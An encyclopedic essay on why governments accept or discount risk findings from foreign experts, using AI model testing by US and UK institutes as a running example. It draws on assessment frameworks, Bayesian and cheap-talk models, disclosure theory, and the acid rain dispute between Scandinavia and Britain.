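# Whether governments accept risk findings produced by another country's experts

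## What it means to accept another country's risk findings

Governments often learn of a danger from research done in another country. Their own scientists may lack the data, instruments or money to repeat the work, and the foreign researchers may answer to a competitor or an enemy. Much of the scholarship on how governments respond to such findings concerns environmental disputes and arms control.

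Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same problem. Much of the published evidence on its risks comes from American and British sources: the companies that build the most capable models, university groups, and two government testing bodies. The two bodies are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Someone in any country can use a model to write malicious software, and the victims may live on another continent. A government in Jakarta or Beijing therefore has to decide how far to rely on tests designed abroad by people who work for companies or states with a large stake in AI.

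### Findings, assessments and four levels of acceptance

A risk finding is a research result about how likely or severe a harm is, such as a test result, a measurement or an estimate from a mathematical model. An assessment is an organised expert review of existing research, written to inform governments. In *Designing effective assessments* (2001), a workshop report for the European Environment Agency, Eckley uses "assessment" to mean the whole process of gathering, weighing and presenting expert knowledge. This broader definition is useful because a government can object to the process without disputing the conclusions.

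A single-country finding is a risk finding that experts from one country produced and published, whether they work in government, a company or a university. The boundary is not always clear. A joint British and American test involves two countries, but a government outside that alliance may see little difference between it and a single-country finding.

A government can accept another country's risk finding at four levels, depending on how it responds. For example, CAISI might publish a test in which a freely downloadable model broke into the control software of water utilities. At the lowest level of acceptance, Indonesia's delegates could hear the result quoted at an international meeting and raise no objection. At the second level, Indonesia's cybersecurity agency could cite the test in a bulletin to utilities. At the third, Indonesia could formally endorse the finding, for instance by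 signing a declaration that states it as fact. At the highest level, Indonesia could change its policy because of the finding, for instance by forbidding utilities to run such models on the networks that control their pumps.

The example is invented, but governments do formally endorse findings from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. When the IPCC finishes a report, government delegates must agree on each sentence of its summary, a procedure called line-by-line approval.

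Governments do not always move through these levels in order. One may sign a declaration and then do nothing, and another may quietly protect its water systems while its diplomats call the American test propaganda. Policy changes are also hard to trace to their causes because, as Eckley observes, many things influence a decision at once.

The lowest level of acceptance is the hardest to interpret. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) mentions the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review meant chiefly for the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. Those governments had little interest in the reviewers' questions and largely ignored the result. Such silence would pass for acceptance at the lowest level, although it involved no belief in the findings.

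### Credibility, legitimacy and salience

An influential account of why governments use some assessments and ignore others came from the Global Environmental Assessment Project, a Harvard research programme. By 2001 its members had examined more than a dozen assessment processes, on subjects such as climate change, ozone depletion and chemicals. They published their conclusions in working papers, including Clark, Mitchell and colleagues' *Information as Influence* (2002), and then in a book that opens with Clark, Mitchell and Cash's chapter *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (2006). They claim that three judgements by an audience determine whether it changes its thinking or conduct in response to an assessment.

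Credibility is the judgement that a finding is technically sound. Few officials can check a laboratory measurement themselves, so, as Cash and colleagues explain, they judge it indirectly by asking who did the work, whether the organisation has been right before, and whether anyone's interests influenced the result.

Legitimacy is the judgement that the researchers produced the finding fairly and considered the interests and views of those it affects. The audience judges this by looking at who took part, who chose them, and how they vetted and released the information.

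Salience is the relevance of a finding to a decision the government faces. It depends a good deal on timing and scale. A farmer needs to know when the rains will come as well as how much rain to expect, and a forecast that arrives after planting is useless to him even if it is accurate.

Cash and colleagues argue that each of the three judgements has a threshold. Excellent scores on two cannot make up for falling below the threshold on the third, so scientists who put all their effort into technical quality can still fail. The thresholds differ from issue to issue and can change over time. Cash and colleagues do not say where the thresholds lie in any given case, which makes the claim hard to refute, because after any failure an analyst can say that one of the judgements must have fallen short.

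The audience makes all three judgements, so two readers of the same document can reach different ones. Cash and colleagues give the example of groundwater in the American Great Plains. State officials may trust an aquifer study because the state's own geologists wrote it and other scientists reviewed it. Local landowners may dismiss the same study because they think its authors do not know conditions on their land, and may reject the rules that follow because nobody consulted them. The gap can be wider between countries. A British test of an AI model could have legitimacy for the Australian government, if its officials helped to plan the test, and none for the Chinese government. Cash and colleagues also note that people more readily judge information credible or legitimate when others already do, so an early refusal by a large country carries some weight abroad.

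The paper's most relevant case concerns forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that brings drought to some regions and floods to others. In 1994 American agencies and the universities of Hawaii and Guam set up a forecasting centre for the US-affiliated Pacific islands. Its staff met local water managers and farmers regularly, asked what they needed to know, and built local rainfall and streamflow data into the forecasts. Users considered the forecasts credible and the process fair. In southern Africa the nearest equivalent was the International Research Institute for Climate Prediction, based at Columbia University in New York and funded by a US government agency. It struggled as a foreign entity, and researchers cited by Cash and colleagues advised it to work through local institutions, which could give it a legitimacy it could not establish on its own.

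The comparison cannot establish that forecasts were used less because they were foreign, although it suggests this. The Pacific islands in the study all had political ties to the United States, so the forecasters there were less foreign. Farmers in southern Africa also received forecasts late, did not know how to interpret them, and sometimes lacked the means to act on them. Any of these problems would have kept farmers from using the forecasts even if a trusted local body had issued them.

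### Neutrality, openness and participation

A research body can choose its own design, though not how a foreign ministry will judge it. Three design features recur in proposals for making findings acceptable abroad.

Neutrality means having no stake, real or perceived, in what the finding says. Its main purpose is to make findings more credible, since audiences discount results that they think somebody's interests produced. It also affects legitimacy, because a body with a stake looks unfair to those on the other side. In Atlantic Canada in the late 1980s and early 1990s, the scientific committee that estimated fish stocks was closely tied to the Department of Fisheries and Oceans. Inshore fishermen regarded the department as political and thought the same of its scientists. The US National Academies' *Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process* makes the general point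 that an assessment loses credibility and legitimacy when people believe it is controlled by the body that ordered it. CAISI and UK AISI are part of their governments, so they face this problem from the start.

Openness means publishing data, methods, funding and disagreements so that outsiders can check the work. It should raise credibility among those able to do the checking, and legitimacy among those who want to see how the experts reached their conclusions. But opponents of an assessment can use a frank account of scientific disagreement against it, and Cash and colleagues report that they do. Openness is also difficult in AI testing because evaluators often rely on a held-out benchmark, a test whose questions they keep secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. The secrecy protects the measurement but also prevents a foreign government from inspecting it.

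Participation means that affected countries help frame the question, do the research or review the result. It is meant mainly to raise legitimacy. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries questioned a process that included few of their scientists and little of their perspective. Participation can also raise salience, because participants can ask for the answers they need, and sometimes it improves the science. Before the northern cod stocks off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed, the official calculations used catch rates from the offshore fleet and could not include the falling catches that inshore fishermen were seeing. The inshore fishermen complained that this was unfair, and the omission turned out to make the calculations less accurate as well.

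A more recent and more hopeful case involves satellite data on water. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* describes a programme in which a space agency and a development organisation placed their regional hubs inside institutions that people in the region already respected. According to the paper, this gave the work legitimacy, and the trust that followed brought together national agencies that had historically guarded their data.

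The governments most affected by a finding also have the most at stake in its wording, so when their delegates join the work, outsiders may suspect that politics shaped the science. Excluding the delegates protects credibility but reduces legitimacy, and often salience too, because isolated experts tend to answer questions that no ministry has asked. The National Academies recommend that experts keep a veto over scientific content wherever governments review the text. The veto covers the wording of results but doesn't settle who chooses the question, and much of the dispute over fairness is about that choice. Cash and colleagues admit that they found no formula for balancing participation and neutrality.

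### How well the three judgements hold up

Heink and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, object that the three terms (relevance is their word for salience) are loosely defined and hard to measure. Later uses of the framework support this objection. Cash and colleagues define information as credible when an actor perceives it as meeting scientific standards. *From regional climate models to usable information* borrows their definitions but calls information credible when it meets those standards, which it takes to be the scientific community's own norms. If a government disbelieves a sound test, the test lacks credibility with that government under the original wording, but under the later wording it is still credible and the government is mistaken. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the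 World Health Organization* replaces credibility with "quality", which most readers would take to be a property of the work itself.

The boundary between the terms is also unclear. A suspicion of bias counts against credibility because it suggests the result is wrong, and against legitimacy because it suggests the process was rigged, so two analysts could classify the same complaint differently. In *Keeping global environmental assessments fit for purpose*, a Dutch government study that draws on interviews with scientists and policymakers, Maas, Kok and Lucas (2020) add that the parties to an assessment disagree about what each criterion requires, and that steps to meet one party's interpretation can prevent the assessment from meeting another's.

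The terms can still be defended because they separate reasons for rejection that call for different remedies. If a ministry thinks a measurement is wrong, it may change its mind when its own laboratory gets the same number. Replication will do little to persuade a ministry that objects because nobody consulted it, and neither replication nor a seat on the committee will help if the finding has no bearing on any decision before the government. This defence seems right, but it depends on governments giving their real reasons. The National Academies say that people in environmental disputes commonly argue about facts when they disagree about values, such as how much cost a given risk justifies. An official who attacks the method of an AI test may likewise have no doubts about the method.

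### Interests or institutional design

The main difficulty with all the evidence on this subject is that a government may accept or reject a finding because of its own interests, regardless of what the research body is like or whether the government trusts it. For example, a country whose companies trail in AI has reason to welcome evidence that the leading models are dangerous, while a country about to export those models has reason to doubt it.

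The Harvard framework is open to this objection because it was derived from failures. Eckley explains that the project's researchers found it easier to recognise assessments that had failed to influence policy than to define success, so they examined the failures and sorted the causes under three headings. But people who dislike a conclusion because it would harm their interests also tend to call the process unfair and the science weak. In that case, their low opinion of the research body is a result of the rejection, not the cause, as the framework assumes. Oliver and Pearce, in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, argue that the three perceptions determine whether policymakers use evidence, but also that people's beliefs and values shape what they see as a problem in the first place. If so, policymakers have partly formed their judgement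 before the report arrives.

Governments' interests also influence how an assessment is designed. Maas and colleagues describe assessment procedures as a compromise that reflects the balance of power among the parties. Governments that already want to act on a danger may be the ones that set up an open body with many members, while governments that don't may stay away. Researchers would then find that broad participation is correlated with acceptance, even if participation had no effect.

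To tell whether a government's interests or the expert body's design explains acceptance, a researcher has to vary one and hold the other constant. The cleanest comparison would show officials the same finding, with the same burden on their country, and randomly attribute it to one of two bodies with different designs. If interests explain everything, officials' answers should not depend on which body is named. A researcher can also keep the body the same and vary the burden of acting on its findings. A government that believes a foreign institute when its findings are easy to act on, but disputes its methods when they are hard to act on, is probably not responding to the institute's design.

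Governments have rarely received the same finding from two bodies that differ only in design. The closest comparison is between two reports with similar conclusions from a body that changed its rules in between, for example by admitting scientists from a country that had objected to the first report. Even then, someone has to check that the new members did not soften the text, since governments accept milder findings more easily from anyone. The body's design and the burden of acting on its findings may both matter. Governments probably accept findings that impose almost no burden from almost any competent source and resist ruinous ones from every source, so design would matter mostly for findings between those extremes.

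Some cases are therefore much more informative than others. A government's acceptance of a convenient finding reveals very little about the research body. It is much more informative when a government accepts a rival's finding that goes against its own interests, or rejects a finding that would have served them. Formal models of distrust follow the same logic, in which a listener learns most from a speaker who reports something against his own advantage. Even in the informative cases, the reason for acceptance can be unclear. If a government gives way after its own scientists have joined the measurements, its ministers may have come to see the process as fair, or their scientists may simply have told them in private that the numbers were right.

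## Theoretical models of why governments discount a rival's findings

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how a listener should treat information from someone with a stake in the listener's decision. Their models mostly concern salesmen, advisers and regulated firms. A government reading a rival's risk finding is in a similar position, because the researchers know more than it does and may want it to act in a way that suits them. In these models, a government can discount a finding by reasoning correctly about who produced it, without prejudice or ill will. Political scientists have offered other explanations, based on professional ties between experts and on what each country's public regards as proof.

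### How suspicion weakens a warning

Suppose Indonesia's cybersecurity agency thinks there is a 20% chance that a new, freely downloadable Chinese AI model can break into the control systems of water utilities. A foreign institute then tests the model and publishes a warning. The agency should raise its estimate less if the institute would often issue such a warning about a harmless model.

The agency can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to work out how much a warning should change its estimate of danger. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models that worry the agency equally, 200 are dangerous and 800 are harmless. A neutral institute, which makes only honest mistakes, reports danger for 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones, so it warns about 180 dangerous models and 80 harmless ones. Since 180 of its 260 warnings are right,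 a warning raises the agency's estimate that a model is dangerous from 20% to 69%.

The agency might instead think the institute favours alarm, perhaps because the institute's government wants its own companies to displace Chinese ones. Such an institute might report danger for 98% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones. It would warn about 196 dangerous models and 480 harmless ones, so its warning would raise the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only to 29%. This institute misses fewer dangerous models than the neutral one, but the agency discounts its warning because it would probably have issued one even if the model were harmless.

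The alarmist institute's warnings are less persuasive than the neutral institute's, but its reassurances are more so. The neutral institute clears 740 models, of which 20 are dangerous, so its reassurance lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous to 2.7%. The alarmist institute clears only 324, of which 4 are dangerous, so its reassurance lowers the estimate to about 1.2%. Other sources, such as the company that built the model, might favour reassurance. If the company reports danger for 40% of dangerous models and 2% of harmless ones, its warning is more persuasive than either institute's.

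| Source, as the agency sees it | Reports danger when it exists | Reports danger when it does not | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after a report of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 69% | 2.7% |
| Favours alarm | 98% | 60% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Favours reassurance | 40% | 2% | 83% | 13% |

The error rates in the table are the agency's beliefs, and they may be wrong. If the agency mistakes a neutral institute for an alarmist one, the institute's warning raises the agency's estimate only to 29%. More often the agency will be unsure which kind of institute it is dealing with. If it thinks the two are equally likely, a warning raises its estimate to 40%, which is closer to the figure for an alarmist institute than to the figure for a neutral one.

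The same warning also raises the agency's estimate of the probability that the institute is alarmist from 50% to 72%, because alarmists issue more warnings. This complicates the dispute over whether distrust of a source leads governments to reject its findings or results from their dislike of those findings. Even a government with no interest in the result, reasoning correctly, will think less of an institute that reports something improbable. A good record could restore the institute's standing, but records build up slowly when the dangers are rare. A warning can also look like a false alarm afterwards if governments heeded it and nothing happened.

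A second opinion helps to the extent that its source makes different errors. A second warning from another neutral institute, working independently, would raise the estimate from 69% to 95%. A second warning from another alarmist institute would raise it from 29% to 40%, and probably by less, since two institutes that answer to the same government are likely to make the same mistakes. If the alarmist institute and the model's developer separately reported danger, the estimate would reach 89%.

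### Advisers who speak against their bias

Calvert, a political scientist, showed in a 1985 model of imperfect advice that a rational decision maker may do better with a biased adviser than with a neutral one, even when biased advice is no easier to get and has no other advantage. This is because advice has practical value only if it could change the decision.

Suppose that keeping the model off utility networks is cheap and a successful attack would be very damaging, so the Indonesian agency will ban the model unless it estimates the probability of danger at below 2%. Consulting the neutral institute is then pointless, because a warning would support the ban and a report of safety would lower the estimate only to 2.7%, still above the threshold. The alarmist institute can change the decision, because its report of safety would lower the estimate to 1.2%. If the ban were expensive and the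 agency would impose it only above 50%, only the neutral institute's warning could lead to a ban, because the alarmist institute's warning would raise the estimate only to 29%.

An agency that already leans towards a ban has reason to consult a source that shares its leaning. Psychologists call this habit selective exposure and usually treat it as a failure of reasoning, but Calvert derives it from the assumption that decision makers maximise their own benefit. So if one government reads only alarmist institutes and another reads only reassuring ones, an observer can't conclude that either is irrational. Experts on one side would still find it hard to influence the government on the other.

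Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's model to foreign policy. When an adviser recommends against a policy he was expected to favour, he alerts the leader to harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. Myers thinks such advice matters especially to leaders who will be held responsible for a foreign policy mistake. The argument requires the leader to know which way the adviser leans. A government that misjudges a foreign institute's interests may mistake a routine statement for one made against those interests, or overlook a real one.

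### Claims that nobody can check

The arithmetic so far treats the institute's error rates as fixed. But a real institute knows that foreign officials discount its warnings, and it can choose its words accordingly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when both sides think strategically and can communicate only through cheap talk, meaning claims that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that the listener cannot check.

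In the simplest version of their model, the institute learns the severity of a danger, *m*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It sends a message to the government, which then chooses a level of precaution, *y*. The government wants precautions to match the severity, so its loss is (*y* − *m*)². The institute wants precautions to exceed the severity by a fixed amount *b*, the bias, so its loss is (*y* − *m* − *b*)². Both sides know *b*. The bias can arise without bad faith, since the institute's country might want stricter precautions because it would bear less of the cost.

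Honest reporting of exact figures can't last in this setting. Let *b*, the gap between the precautions the institute wants and those the government would choose, be 0.1. If the government believed exact figures, an institute that had measured 0.4 would report 0.5 to get the precautions it wanted. The government would learn to subtract 0.1, and the institute would then have reason to add more. Vague messages can survive because the institute can then exaggerate only by a large amount, which may lead to more precautions than it wants. Suppose the institute may say only "low" or "high", and the government responds to "low" with precautions of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. At a true severity of 0.2, the institute would like precautions of 0.3. It says "low" because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is.

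The boundary between two messages has to fall where the institute is indifferent between them. The government responds to each message with the midpoint of the range it covers, because all severities are equally likely. At a boundary *a*, the institute's preferred precaution, *a* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints of the ranges on either side. A line of algebra shows that each range must then be wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest range has width *w* and there are *N* messages, the widths add up to

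*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *w* must be greater than zero, *N* distinct messages are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the institute can use at most two. "Low" covers severities from 0 to 0.3, and "high" covers those from 0.3 to 1. With a bias of 0.01, the institute can use up to seven messages. With a bias of 0.25 or more, it can use only one, which conveys nothing because the institute sends it whatever the severity.

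The ranges are uneven, so an institute that leans towards alarm can give fairly precise information about small dangers but only vague information about large ones. At *b* = 0.1, it cannot credibly tell a foreign government that a danger is catastrophic rather than moderately serious. If it says "catastrophic", the government concludes only that the danger is above 0.3 and takes precautions of 0.65. An institute that leans towards reassurance is most precise when it reports serious danger and vaguer about small dangers.

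Distrust also hurts the institute. Its average loss in this example is about 0.093 with no communication, about 0.041 with two messages, and 0.01 if the government could rely on exact reports. So before it knows what it will find, the institute would prefer to give up the freedom to exaggerate, provided foreign governments believed it had done so. That gives a self-interested research body a reason to accept outside auditors or commit to its methods in advance.

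In general, when the two sides' wishes differ at every level of severity, the speaker can convey only which of a finite number of ranges the severity falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, gave a counterexample and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds. Utgoff (2005) explains in *Credible Signaling in the “Letter of Recommendation” Game* that the model permits every number of messages from one up to the maximum. Communication can therefore fail even when the bias is small. If a government ignores everything a rival's institute publishes, the institute has no reason to choose its words carefully, which in turn gives the government no reason to start reading.

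Utgoff also extends the model to a professor who recommends two students to an employer. If the professor can rank the students without saying how good either is, the professor can communicate some information that the original model didn't allow. Similarly, if an AI testing institute exaggerated every AI model's dangers by about the same amount, its claim that one was more dangerous than another could be believable even though neither rating would be. The argument fails if the two AI models come from rival countries and the institute favours one of them.

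*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) analyses a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased adviser, a friendly adviser who shares the leader's aims but knows less, or both. It finds that more advice can be worse. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may have to stop consulting the friendly adviser to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader gives up on the informed adviser instead. A possible explanation for the first step is that exaggeration is risky when the leader knows little, because it may push policy further than even the adviser wants. Once other advice has narrowed the range of possibilities, a small exaggeration moves policy a small way in the direction the adviser likes. A government's own laboratory could therefore make a rival less honest when the rival offers claims without evidence, although the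 laboratory is valuable when the rival supplies evidence it can check.

### Evidence that others can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into cheap talk models and models in which the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. The second group leads to much more hopeful conclusions. Its standard example, from *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981), is a salesman who earns a commission and has several pieces of data about his product. He may conceal any of the data or be vague, but he may not say anything false, because the buyer could catch him with a product demonstration or he could be punished under a truth-in-advertising law.

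Milgrom proves that a seller discloses everything relevant to the buyer's decision, even when it is unfavorable. Suppose that three governments have each tested their own country's AI model and want to export it. The tests put the probability that the model is dangerous at 10%, 50% and 90%. If all three governments stay silent, buyers assume the average, 50%, so the government with the 10% result gains by publishing it. Buyers then know that a silent government has either 50% or 90%, and assume 70%, so the government with the 50% result gains by publishing too. Buyers can then infer the last government's result, 90%, even if it stays silent.

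Milgrom's more general proof starts from the fact that the salesman can always disclose everything. Whatever he reports must therefore leave the buyer with an opinion at least as favourable as the full data would. But the opinion of a buyer who reasons correctly can't be too favourable on average, so the reports must leave the buyer with the same opinion as full disclosure in every case.

In this equilibrium, the buyer is extremely sceptical and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be. He treats vague statements the same way, so if the salesman says that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer infers that it barely meets it. A foreign ministry that reasoned like this would take a developer's statement that a model is "below the danger threshold" to mean that it is only just below.

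When claims are checkable in this sense, the source's neutrality matters much less. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell but still gets all the data. An underground nuclear explosion is close to fully checkable because it shakes seismometers in many countries at once, so a government with its own instruments need not trust a rival's announcement.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether a decision maker needs rival sources to bring out the truth. One interested source may be enough if he is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and what each party wants. If he isn't, competition between sources doesn't always bring out the truth, but it can when their interests are sufficiently opposed, because each has reason to reveal what the other would like to hide. A third country with few experts of its own may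 therefore learn a lot from American tests of Chinese models and Chinese tests of American ones, if each side publishes evidence the other can't falsify.

### Where checking fails

Milgrom's result depends on a strong assumption, stated explicitly, that the buyer can check both the salesman's data and his claim to have reported everything he knows. The buyer therefore always notices when the salesman is hiding something. Governments seldom have that ability, and they rarely know how many tests a foreign laboratory ran before it published one.

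A government's silence about a model is much weaker evidence of danger when its tests may have been inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose investigations sometimes produce inconclusive results. The seller announces good news and stays silent about bad news, so the buyer can't tell whether a silent seller has bad news or no result. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous. If each model's home government tests it but half the tests are inconclusive, the governments publish 400 clean results and say nothing about the other 600 models, including all 200 dangerous ones. A model with no published result then has a 33% chance of being dangerous. If every test were conclusive, such a model would certainly be dangerous.

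Secret data cause a related problem. If an intelligence agency won't reveal how it learned of a weapons programme, its claim is cheap talk to foreigners, however good its evidence. The same is partly true of a held-out benchmark, because its questions are secret. Releasing the data doesn't help a government that lacks the people or computers to examine them. Officials in Jakarta may have to take on trust a set of model weights and test logs that officials in London can check. Such a government can ask someone else to do the checking, but then it has to trust the checker, so the checker's neutrality matters too.

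Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports as many of the most favourable items as the buyer can absorb. The buyer assumes that each item left out is no better than the worst one he was shown. He isn't fooled, but he ends up knowing less than the salesman. Something similar happens when a minister reads ten pages on a large body of research.

A source can also influence the decision through its choice of test, even if it publishes everything. Suppose the Indonesian agency will ban any model that is at least as likely as not to be dangerous. An institute that wants as many bans as possible could design a test that flags all 200 dangerous models and 200 of the 800 harmless ones. Half of the flagged models are then dangerous, so the agency bans all 400, twice as many as it would with a perfect test. It does so even though it knows exactly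 how the test works, because the test is still the best information it has. Publishing everything does not prevent this, so a government that wants a better test has to help design it or build its own.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that adding sources can leave a decision maker worse off when disclosing information is a burden to the source. Each source discloses less because it expects the others to inform the decision maker. The problem doesn't arise when the burden comes from concealing or falsifying information instead.

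Their main theorem is more encouraging for joint research. Roughly, when two parties begin with different estimates, each believes that a more informative experiment will on average move the other's estimate closer to its own. Suppose an institute thinks a danger is 80% likely, a government thinks it is 20% likely, and they agree to a neutral test that reports danger 90% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it is not. The institute expects the government's estimate to rise to 52% on average, and the government expects the institute's to fall to 48%. Both therefore have reason to agree to the test, but they must do so before the result is known and must believe in the same error rates.

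### Expert networks and national ways of establishing facts

In the economic models, each government is a single actor that weighs messages from abroad. The political scientist Peter Haas instead considered the people within governments. In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, he described epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a commitment to some policy goal. Their members work in different countries. Toxicologists in two countries' ministries, for example, may agree more readily with each other about what makes a good study than with their own finance ministers.

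Haas argued that such networks gain influence when politicians face a technical problem they don't understand. Ministers turn to experts for advice, and some of them take permanent posts in the administration. A foreign finding then reaches the minister through an official who works for him, trained with the people who produced it, and can vouch for their methods. In the earlier arithmetic, this replaces a source the minister suspects with one he doesn't. The network also spreads the skills needed to check findings, so governments can verify some claims they would otherwise have to take on trust.

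Cause and effect are as hard to separate here as they are with the design of assessments, because a government that already wants to act on a danger may appoint experts who say it should. Haas distinguished experts from lobbyists by arguing that experts should withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermines their beliefs about causes, while an interest group would carry on. The experts' shared policy goal still makes it harder for them to claim neutrality. A foreign ministry may regard a tight international network of worried specialists as a single alarmist source, and give ten signatures little more weight than one.

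Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, doubts that shared professional standards are enough to lead countries to the same conclusions. In *Designs on Nature* (2005) she compared the politics of biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany. All three are rich democracies with excellent scientists who read the same journals, but they reached different public conclusions about genetically modified crops and embryo research. She attributed part of the difference to what she called civic epistemologies, a society's established ways of testing claims before using them to make collective decisions.

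In her account, Americans expect experts with opposing interests to attack each other's evidence in court or at a hearing, and they strongly trust formal, quantitative methods. The British rely more on experienced people with a record of public service. Germans expect a committee that represents the relevant institutions and viewpoints to reach a common position through reasoning. A finding accepted under one of these approaches can be rejected under another. A German official may see an American risk estimate that survived a lawsuit as the product of a quarrel among interested parties, while an American may see the German committee's consensus as a deal made behind closed doors.

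If Jasanoff is right, a government may doubt a foreign finding simply because the finding has not passed through the procedure that makes facts official at home, rather than because of its interests or a suspicion of bias. But almost any rejection can be attributed to national culture after the event, so her account is most useful when the same country objects to the same kind of procedure across several issues, including ones where its interests point in different directions.

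### What the theories predict

The theories differ most on how much an expert body's neutrality matters. In the cheap-talk model, it matters more than nearly anything else, because experts cannot credibly convey any information when the conflict of interest is large enough. Milgrom's model implies that neutrality hardly matters when outsiders can check the claims and detect omissions. Calvert's reasoning implies that a neutral body will sometimes be less persuasive than a biased one that reports against its interest, so an exporting country's warning about its own product should be more persuasive than a competitor's warning about it. For Haas, professional standing matters more than institutional independence. Jasanoff's comparison implies that a body designed to look neutral in one country may look partisan in another.

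The bias *b*, which measures how far apart the two countries' preferred policies are, also helps to state more precisely the question of whether interests or institutional design explain acceptance. When the gap is small, even an unsupported claim can convey a good deal, and elaborate safeguards add little. When it is large, a government should ignore unsupported claims from the rival but may still accept evidence that it can check. The models therefore predict that design has more effect on whether a government believes a finding as the conflict of interest grows. Even a government fully persuaded by the evidence may still refuse to act if the burden of acting is too great.

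If the disclosure models are right, publishing data and methods will do most to persuade countries with laboratories strong enough to check the findings, while other countries will go by who did the work or who vouches for it. Partial openness should help less than its advocates hope, since outsiders can't tell what the source left out. In the cheap-talk model, publishing more documents that outsiders can't verify should have no effect. Haas would expect openness to work through experts who share the authors' standards, and Jasanoff would expect it to work only if the published material takes a form of proof the receiving country recognises.

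In the economic models, participation helps only when the new participants can check the evidence, have interests opposed to those of the original researchers, or influence which test is used. Adding one capable rival should therefore achieve much more than adding five allies of the lead country. Haas expects participation to work through scientists who go home and advise their own ministries, so the effect should take years to appear and be strongest where those scientists hold official posts. On Jasanoff's account, including a foreign scientist may not be enough. Acceptance should improve when a country's own advisory bodies examine the finding by their usual procedure, even if they add no new evidence.

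## Case histories of environmental disputes

In each of four well-known environmental disputes, a government doubted a risk finding from abroad, and researchers or officials then changed how they gathered evidence. These cases show what governments did after each change and, for acid rain, what ministers told one another in private. The disputes can't show how often such changes succeed, because historians pay more attention to cases where something happened.

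### Acid rain

Svante Odén, a Swedish soil scientist, made acid rain a public issue in October 1967 with an article in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. IVL, Sweden's environmental research institute, describes this as an unconventional step for a scientist. According to the European Environment Agency, Odén had concluded that rising sulphur dioxide emissions were making rain more acidic, and he linked this to the acidification of Swedish rivers. Power stations release sulphur dioxide when they burn coal or oil, and it forms acid in the clouds. The prevailing south-westerly wind carries part of the pollution from Britain and central Europe to Scandinavia, where thin soils over granite can't neutralise the acid. The acid also releases aluminium from the soil, and the aluminium poisons fish.

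Sweden presented its evidence on acid rain at a United Nations conference in Stockholm in 1972. Norway ran its own research programme from 1972 to 1980. Both countries came to blame British power stations, among others, for the acidity of their southern lakes.

The British government and the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state body that ran the power stations in England and Wales, disputed this. In May 1984 Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, told Parliament that the link between power stations and the damage was "uncertain" (Hansard, 1984). She added that Britain's share of European emissions had fallen from 25% in 1950 to 11%, and rejected criticism that singled Britain out.

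Three days after Thatcher's answer to Parliament, her chief scientific adviser was less doubtful about the lakes. In *Presentation on Acid Deposition*, a note preparing her for a scientific briefing at her country house, Nicholson (1984) expected ministers to come away thinking that scientists understood the acidification of lakes and streams fairly well. He wrote that the long-term solution was to reduce emissions from power stations and vehicles. He thought forest dieback, however, was complex and poorly understood. Thatcher's answer wasn't false, since it covered both kinds of damage, but grouping them together made the evidence about fish seem weaker than it was.

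According to the briefing slides, fitting one large power station with scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide by washing the flue gas with limestone, would cost £135 million to £160 million. A proposal from the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, would have required Britain to cut its emissions from large plants by 60% by 1995, at an estimated investment of £1.4 billion.

But British scepticism also had some scientific support. One slide contrasted a 1972 Swedish claim that acidification was the likely cause of slower forest growth with a 1982 conference statement that further analysis hadn't confirmed any such decline. Another plotted fish stocks in Norwegian lakes against both calcium and sulphate, because calcium affects whether fish survive in acid water. A government that suspected Scandinavian scientists of being alarmist could point to a warning they had withdrawn.

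#### The joint academies' programme

The polluter, the CEGB, proposed the joint investigation. According to *The rationale, design and management of the Surface Waters Acidification Programme* (1991), an account by the treasurer of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, the CEGB had set up a large research programme of its own. Its chairman, Walter Marshall, realised that critics would distrust the results however sound they were. In March 1983 he asked whether the Royal Society would run an independent five-year study at the CEGB's expense. The CEGB would help set the study's objectives, scope and scale at the start and then have no further say.

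The Royal Society ran the Surface Waters Acidification Programme (SWAP) with the Norwegian and Swedish academies, and the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) and the National Coal Board paid £5 million for it. Under the cheap-talk model, a distrusted source should give up in advance the freedom to influence the result. Walter Marshall, the CEGB's chairman, came close to doing this when he offered to fund the programme, but the sponsors still had a good deal of influence over the question it studied.

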